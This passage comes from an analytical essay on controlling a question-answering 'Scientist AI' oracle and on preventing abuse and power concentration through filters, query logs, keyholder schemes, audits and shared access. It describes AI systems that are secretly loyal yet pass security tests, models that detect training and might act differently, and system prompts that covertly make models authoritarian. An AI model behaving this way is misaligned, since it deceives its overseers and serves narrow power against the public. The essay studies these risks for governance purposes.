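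The formal rule could make things worse. It counts only the harm that answering would add beyond the harm of refusing, and if a refusal would already expose the writer, answering adds almost nothing. A filter that accounted for this would not block the answer. To protect her, it would have to judge the question before anyone computed an answer, and refuse all 400 times. Similarly, if a filter refused only questions about flawed ciphers, attackers would learn from the refusals which ciphers to study.

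### Who defines harm and who can switch off the filter

The 2026 paper leaves the designers to define the harmful event and set the threshold. It calls this a moral choice that people should make, and doesn't try to settle whether they will choose well. One of its examples of a harmful event is a single actor's economic, computational or political resources passing a set limit. An honest filter using that definition might well refuse to give the governor his list.

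But suppose the governor's staff define harm as a strike that closes the town's hospital. Releasing the list of organisers makes such a strike less likely, so the filter allows it. If the union asks which police units are on leave, the answer may make a strike more likely, so the filter blocks it. The estimator is equally accurate and neutral in both cases.

The controller could also remove the filter, which is part of the code around the estimator. The estimator works just as well without it. Bengio told Wiblin that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity "could just remove the guardrail", and so could a governor who wanted 200 names.

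Training the estimator to know nothing about human behaviour wouldn't solve this problem. To judge whether giving out an address will lead to harm, the filter must predict what the person asking will do with it. That means answering questions about people that the public may not ask, and someone with direct access to the estimator could ask them too. If the behaviour rule is read broadly, it would stop a citizen from asking which officials took bribes, but the controller could still ask which citizens would protest about the bribes. Strict limits on the public might therefore widen the gap between the controller and everyone else.

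*AI Safety* (2026) places Scientist AI inside a wider system with independent verification and operational controls. These safeguards would restrain whoever controls the AI only if someone else ran them. Bengio argues for international agreements partly so that no single party decides how AI is used.

### Whether an oracle and its user form an agent

Some critics doubt that an oracle can stay non-agentic once people routinely follow its answers. Armstrong and O'Rorke noted in 2017 that even an oracle can count as an agent, because it affects the world through its users. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* makes a similar argument about unquestioned advice. If a ministry carries out whatever its oracle recommends, the term "non-agentic" applies to only one part of a larger system that acts.

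Bengio and colleagues replied in 2025 that an oracle's influence is worrying if the oracle has goals, such as making the world more predictable so that its forecasts improve. Training on fixed data gives the oracle no such goal. It also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it hard to pursue a plan. Each question has only one correct probability, so the oracle has little room to choose an answer for its effects. They conceded that a user could still build an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and carrying out the steps.

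LawZero now plans to build such an agent itself. Bengio explained to Wiblin that a program can use the estimator to calculate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose actions accordingly. He expects similar mathematics to guarantee the agent's safety, but the paper published that summer left this to future work.

A person can follow the same procedure by hand. Suppose a police chief who wants to break a port strike lists 20 ways of deploying officers, asks the oracle how likely the port is to be working on Monday under each one, and picks the deployment with the highest probability. On the surface, every question is about a port, so a crude behaviour rule would allow it. If the chief repeats this every morning, the police will pursue that goal about as steadily as an AI agent would.

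The designers' reply seems right about where the goal comes from, which matters a great deal to anyone worried that the machine will scheme against its user. But it makes little difference to the dockers that the goal belongs to the police chief rather than to the machine, because they still face an organisation that is very good at planning against them.

### Evidence so far

There seems to be no published test of Scientist AI yet. The 2026 paper is theoretical, but it suggests how researchers could test the claim that dangerous estimators are rare. They would train many estimators, group them by their scores on the training objective, and search each group for dangerous ones. The search could refute the claim by finding many, but it couldn't prove the claim even if it found none.

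In a LawZero experiment, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed the internal signals of ordinary language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families at one sentence in a text, either by blanking out some of the signals or by adding random noise. They asked each model which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to distinguish blanking from noise. Developers have used blanking during training, so a model might be able to detect that it is in training and behave differently. This is a reason to want an AI with no motive to pretend, but it is not evidence that Scientist AI would lack that motive.

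Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Scientist AI will first be used to check the actions of other companies' AI systems and block harmful ones. Under the 2025 plan, the early version of this filter would be an existing language model with extra training, and only a later version would be trained from scratch. The formal safety argument covers only the later version, because an existing model has already learned to imitate people.

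The first products may therefore be better tests of how well a filter catches harmful requests than of whether an estimator can be neutral. Even if a filter did well on requests from the public, testers would learn little about power concentration unless they also tried requests from the people who run the system, including attempts to redefine harm or turn the filter off.

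## Sharing control of an oracle

A filter can't restrain a controller who can switch it off, so other people have to restrain the controller. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, makes perhaps the fullest case for dividing control of advanced AI among people who can check one another. It is mainly about AI that acts, but part of its argument also applies to a system that only answers questions.

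### What a coup needs from AI

People who seize power illegally have always needed accomplices. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow. But officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Davidson and his co-authors argue that AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI company could build systems that are secretly loyal to them. These systems would pass security tests and act on that loyalty only after an army had deployed them. Or a few insiders could keep exclusive access to an AI far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and use it to gain power until they could stage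 a coup.

| Danger | What the AI must do | What an honest oracle could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces soldiers and officials | Carry out orders | A forecast of which people would obey |
| AI has a secret loyalty | Pursue a hidden goal | Instructions for building such a system |
| A few insiders have exclusive access | Mostly give advice | Nearly everything except the force |

An oracle can replace many of the people who plan for the soldiers, though not the soldiers themselves. If a plot needs 20 planners, lawyers and analysts, and each has a 5 per cent chance of warning somebody, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. If an oracle did most of their work, three people might be enough, and the chance would fall to 14 per cent.

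An oracle could also help coup plotters with timing. Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* (2014) treats military coups as coordination games, in which officers would rather not fight one another and tend to join the side they expect to win. Plotters could ask how many garrisons would join them if they announced on the radio that the capital had fallen. If the oracle had a long record of being right, they could also broadcast its forecast that the coup would succeed, and the forecast might come true only because they had broadcast it.

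Soldiers could still refuse orders, so an oracle is less dangerous in a country with a human army than in one that already has obedient military machines, possibly from a different supplier.

### Models that refuse

If AI replaces people who could refuse an unlawful order, its makers can try to train it to refuse too, as *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have traditionally needed. Claude should refuse to help with one, even if Anthropic asks, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections and a free press can still check the people involved, and whether those people are acting openly.

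OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, set similar limits in 2025, including a ban on helping with persecution or mass surveillance. The October 2026 version is based on faithfulness to human intent, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI.

Both documents only work if the developer trains the model as described and nobody undoes the training. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, but the company also makes some specialised models that don't fully fit it. Anyone with a copy of a model can also retrain it to stop refusing requests.

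Operators can change a model's behaviour more easily with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally don't see. In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) tested how far an authoritarian system prompt would shift 17 models from the United States, China, Russia and the European Union. They used social science questionnaires, short scenarios, and 1,000 realistic requests, such as one for a policy statement on Saudi Arabia's politics. They looked for support for harming people when an authority approves it, submission to authority, and strong commitment to traditional norms.

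Without special instructions, the finished models gave authoritarian responses to roughly 1 to 8 per cent of the realistic requests. When the researchers added a prompt telling the models to secretly promote authoritarian views, 15 of the 17 became more authoritarian, and the increase was very large on the realistic requests. The two exceptions were Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused outright, and YandexGPT 5 Lite, which answered much as before.

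Some of the measurements are rough. AI judges rated the models' free-text answers to the questionnaires, and the researchers corrected for the judges' mistakes with the formula

p = (p̂ − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

where p̂ is the share of answers the judges flagged, TPR is the share of authoritarian answers they caught (0.38), and FPR is the share of other answers they wrongly flagged (0.03). If the judges flagged 10 per cent of a model's answers, the corrected figure would be 0.07 / 0.35, or 20 per cent. With judges that miss so much, the uncertainty is wide. For Grok 4.1 Fast, the corrected rate was 52 per cent, with a range from 34 to 100. The shift under the authoritarian prompt was large enough that this hardly affects the main finding.

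The benchmark measures the views models express, so it doesn't show which models would help plan a coup. It is better evidence about a different abuse, in which an operator turns a model against its users. An honest oracle should resist this better than most of the 17 models did, because an order to promote obedience is not evidence about the world and shouldn't change any of the oracle's probabilities. But the oracle would still give the governor in the strike example his 200 names.

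This is a drawback of building a system without goals. A model with values might refuse to help the governor, but an oracle like Scientist AI's estimator has no values that would make it refuse. But a model with values might also refuse to do things it should, or act on its values in ways its makers never intended, which is the danger oracles are supposed to avoid.

An oracle would at least be a good witness. If it had access to its own query log and a judge asked whether anyone had requested a list of strike organisers, it would answer truthfully, while a model secretly loyal to the governor might not.

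### A service with a log

Since the oracle won't refuse requests on principle, the people around it have to. The usual starting point is structured access, which means letting people use an AI system through a monitored service with rules, without giving them a copy. The operator can check who users are, limit how much they ask, and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. This could stop a police officer from looking up a former girlfriend's address, but it wouldn't constrain a governor who runs the service and writes its rules.

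Somebody outside the governor's office has to read the query log to catch him. The United States checks some FBI searches this way. The FBI can search messages that intelligence agencies collected from foreign targets without individual warrants, and Justice Department lawyers review samples of these searches and report violations to a special court. A court opinion from April 2022, which the government released a year later, described more than 278,000 improper searches. In one case, an analyst had searched for over 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, although only eight of the search terms had close enough ties to foreign influence to justify it. The reviewers found the abuse, but only after the analyst had run the search.

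Nobody can read every query to a busy system. If reviewers read a random share r of the log, the chance that they see at least one of an abuser's k queries is

1 − (1 − r)^k

With r at 1 per cent, a governor who requests all 200 addresses in a single query has a 99 per cent chance of escaping notice. If he requests them one at a time so that each request passes a harm filter, reviewers have an 87 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Filters and logs therefore partly cover each other's weaknesses, although a single request for an address may look innocent to a reviewer.

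The governor might delete entries from the log. Engineers can make deletions easy to detect by adding to each entry a short code computed from the previous entry, so that a missing entry makes the next code wrong. Sending a court a copy of each entry as it arrives also makes deletions easier to detect. But the log won't show what the governor asks a second copy of the oracle that has no log.

### Five keyholders

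Requiring several people to approve a sensitive query can stop an abuse before anyone sees the answer, and cryptography can enforce this requirement. In a scheme Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is one point on a curve that any four of its points determine. Five keyholders each receive a different point. Any four of them can reconstruct the curve and find the key, but three together learn nothing about it.

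Suppose each keyholder would approve a particular abusive query with probability 0.3, and four must agree. If they judge independently, the chance that it passes is

5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.031

or about 3 per cent. If all five follow one leader, it passes whenever the leader approves, which is 30 per cent of the time. Five keys then protect people no better than one.

A stricter rule doesn't help with this, and it blocks more proper queries. The last column below assumes each keyholder independently approves a proper query with probability 0.9.

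| Approvals needed | Abusive query passes, independent keyholders | Abusive query passes, all follow one leader | Proper query passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16 per cent | 30 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 4 of 5 | 3 per cent | 30 per cent | 92 per cent |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2 per cent | 30 per cent | 59 per cent |

Shared control depends heavily on who appoints the keyholders and who can dismiss them. Five of a governor's deputies would probably vote together. A judge, an opposition politician and a data protection officer have different employers and different reasons to object. But even with nobody directing them, they might all approve a bad query in the week after a terrorist attack because they would share the same fear.

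A governor could also keep rewording his query. If the keyholders judged each version afresh, his chance of getting at least one of 20 versions approved would be about 46 per cent, so they would need to see the versions they had already refused. Five keyholders can't vote on millions of routine questions, so somebody has to decide which ones are sensitive enough to need a vote. If that person works for the governor, the keyholders may never see his query.

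### Letting opponents ask

*AI-Enabled Coups* also recommends that AI developers share their best systems with several independent groups, so that nobody has exclusive access. For an oracle run by a government, the obvious candidates are the courts, the legislature and opposition parties. These groups could ask about the minister's dam themselves, so unlike the keyholders, they wouldn't need to guess what the government might ask.

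People with equal access to the oracle can still have unequal access to records. A union that could question the oracle but couldn't see the police files would get worse answers than the governor. If the union had the files too, it could work out who was likely to be on the governor's list and warn them, but more people would then have the private details of everyone in the town. Wider access mostly helps people who can act on an answer, like a court that can order the police to release someone.

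The operator could also give opponents a weaker version of the model or less computing time, or read their questions. A party that asked how voters in three marginal districts would react to a tax cut would reveal to the government where it plans to campaign. The log used to restrain the governor would also expose his opponents' questions if his staff could read it. A court could keep the opposition's log, or each institution could run its own copy of the oracle. Separate copies would make it harder to cut off an institution's access, but would also make theft more likely. If each of five copies has a 2 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance that at least one is stolen that year is nearly 10 per cent.

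Davidson and his co-authors also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one company's secret loyalty or mistake is less likely to affect everything the government runs.

### Outside audits

An outside auditor could check some of the assumptions behind the other safeguards, such as that the opposition gets the same model as the government. The auditor could also look for unlogged queries by comparing the log with the computing time the machines used. If the machines ran for 10,000 hours in a month and the logged queries account for only 7,000, the other 3,000 hours would need an explanation.

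Audits fail if the operator can recognise the auditor. Einwiller and colleagues note that a company could show auditors a well-behaved model and give other users a maliciously altered one, though they see no evidence that anyone is doing so. An auditor hired by the operator may also be reluctant to report problems for fear of losing the contract.

The Logic reports that Bengio wants governments to require auditors or insurers to assess AI products independently, because regulators lack the expertise to evaluate the most advanced models. Insurance would give someone other than the developer a financial reason to look for dangers. But an insurer cares about losses it may have to pay for, so this should work better for accidents than for political abuse. For example, an insurer would lose no money if a governor arrested people who couldn't sue anyone.

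### Open weights and the danger of arming everyone

The most complete way to end exclusive access is to publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with enough computing power can run it. No government could then cut off the opposition's access or read its questions. But publication defeats most of the other safeguards. A downloaded copy has no outside log or keyholders, users can remove its filter, and its makers can't recall it. The governor can also download a copy, and he still has police files that other users lack.

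Publishing the weights also helps criminals and hostile states. Suppose one user in a million would use the oracle to attempt an attack that could kill thousands of people. The expected number of such users is 0.002 among 2,000 judges, legislators and their staff, and 100 among 100 million people who download the weights. For an oracle that could explain how to make a biological weapon, this risk seems to outweigh the benefit of openness, but it is a weak objection to giving courts and legislatures access.

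Rival states complicate sharing control with a legislature, because their spies need only one careless member of its staff. The legislature could reduce this risk by asking its questions inside a secure building and withholding the most dangerous technical answers from everyone, including the government's own staff, unless several keyholders approve. A government that wants exclusive access will probably cite foreign spies whether or not they are its real concern.

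The summary of *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) lists destructive chaos from weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control as separate categories of catastrophic risk. Measures against either of the first two can worsen the other. Bengio made this point in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), warning that licensing requirements and restrictions on open distribution could leave dangerous power with the few laboratories still allowed to work on the strongest systems.

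### LawZero's board and a network of laboratories

Bengio argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that even if the technical problem of controlling AI were solved, the world would still lack institutions to stop people from abusing it. His own organisation, LawZero, has tried to build a small institution of this kind. Bengio expects its board to help decide whom to work with, how to share the research, and how to keep it from becoming "a tool of domination", according to Goldman (2026) in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*.

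LawZero's *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand* (2026) lists the six board members. Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation, chairs the board. The others are Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who runs the Carnegie Endowment; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; John Rose, a former head of Rolls-Royce; Valérie Pisano, who runs the Mila AI institute; and Bengio. Ardern and Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden, sit on an unpaid advisory council.

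These people have varied careers and reputations to protect, which should make them more independent than a governor's deputies. But Bengio is also LawZero's co-president and founded Mila, so he and Pisano are not outsiders. LawZero's announced priorities for the year were fundraising, computing strategy and a larger global presence. The announcement mentions no power to veto a customer or a query. Even with such a power, the board could refuse to supply a government but couldn't stop it from building a similar system from the published theory, or from pressuring LawZero as the US Department of War pressured Anthropic.

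In 2023 Bengio proposed a much larger project, a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies. Governments would provide most of the money, but no single government would run a laboratory. The laboratories would develop AI to defend people against dangerous AI, share their progress with one another, and follow rules against using their AI for military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would set common standards and might pool computing resources. If one of the countries stopped being a democracy, the others would still have AI of comparable strength.

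This proposal applies the reasoning about keyholders to whole countries. A president can't dismiss another country's scientists, but the laboratories would share their work, so a government that took over one of them would get much of what the whole network had learned. Bengio also wanted to keep much of the research confidential so that criminals couldn't design attacks around it. Citizens would then have to trust the laboratories and their overseers, and the laboratories would work closely with national security agencies.

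By September 2026 Bengio was asking for binding rules on companies, and *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* lists licences for the most advanced AI, proof of safety that satisfies independent experts, and compulsory liability insurance. He also named power concentration as one of three global threats. By his own earlier argument, a licence could make that threat worse unless it also governed who may use the system and who reads the logs. Otherwise, a company could prove that its oracle never deceives anyone or escapes, and still sell exclusive access to one ministry.

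Bengio's wider aim is for countries to manage advanced AI as a global public good. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) summarises this as not leaving it solely to markets or geopolitical rivalry. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can easily be kept from using it, as with a lighthouse. An oracle has neither property, since its computing time is limited and its owner can lock people out. Governments would have to make it a public good by paying for the machines and guaranteeing access.

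They would also have to decide what to do about an owner who breaks no laws but grows rich from better answers. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but extreme outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Query logs and keyholders would do little to prevent this, because each question might be an ordinary commercial one.

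Some of an oracle's answers can become public goods once somebody publishes them. A new malaria treatment does more good when every hospital knows about it, and Bengio wanted his laboratories to share such discoveries. Sharing a list of likely strikers with every ministry, party and newspaper, however, would end the governor's monopoly but leave the 200 people on it worse off. The keyholders protect those people better by refusing to answer such questions than by giving anyone access to the answers.
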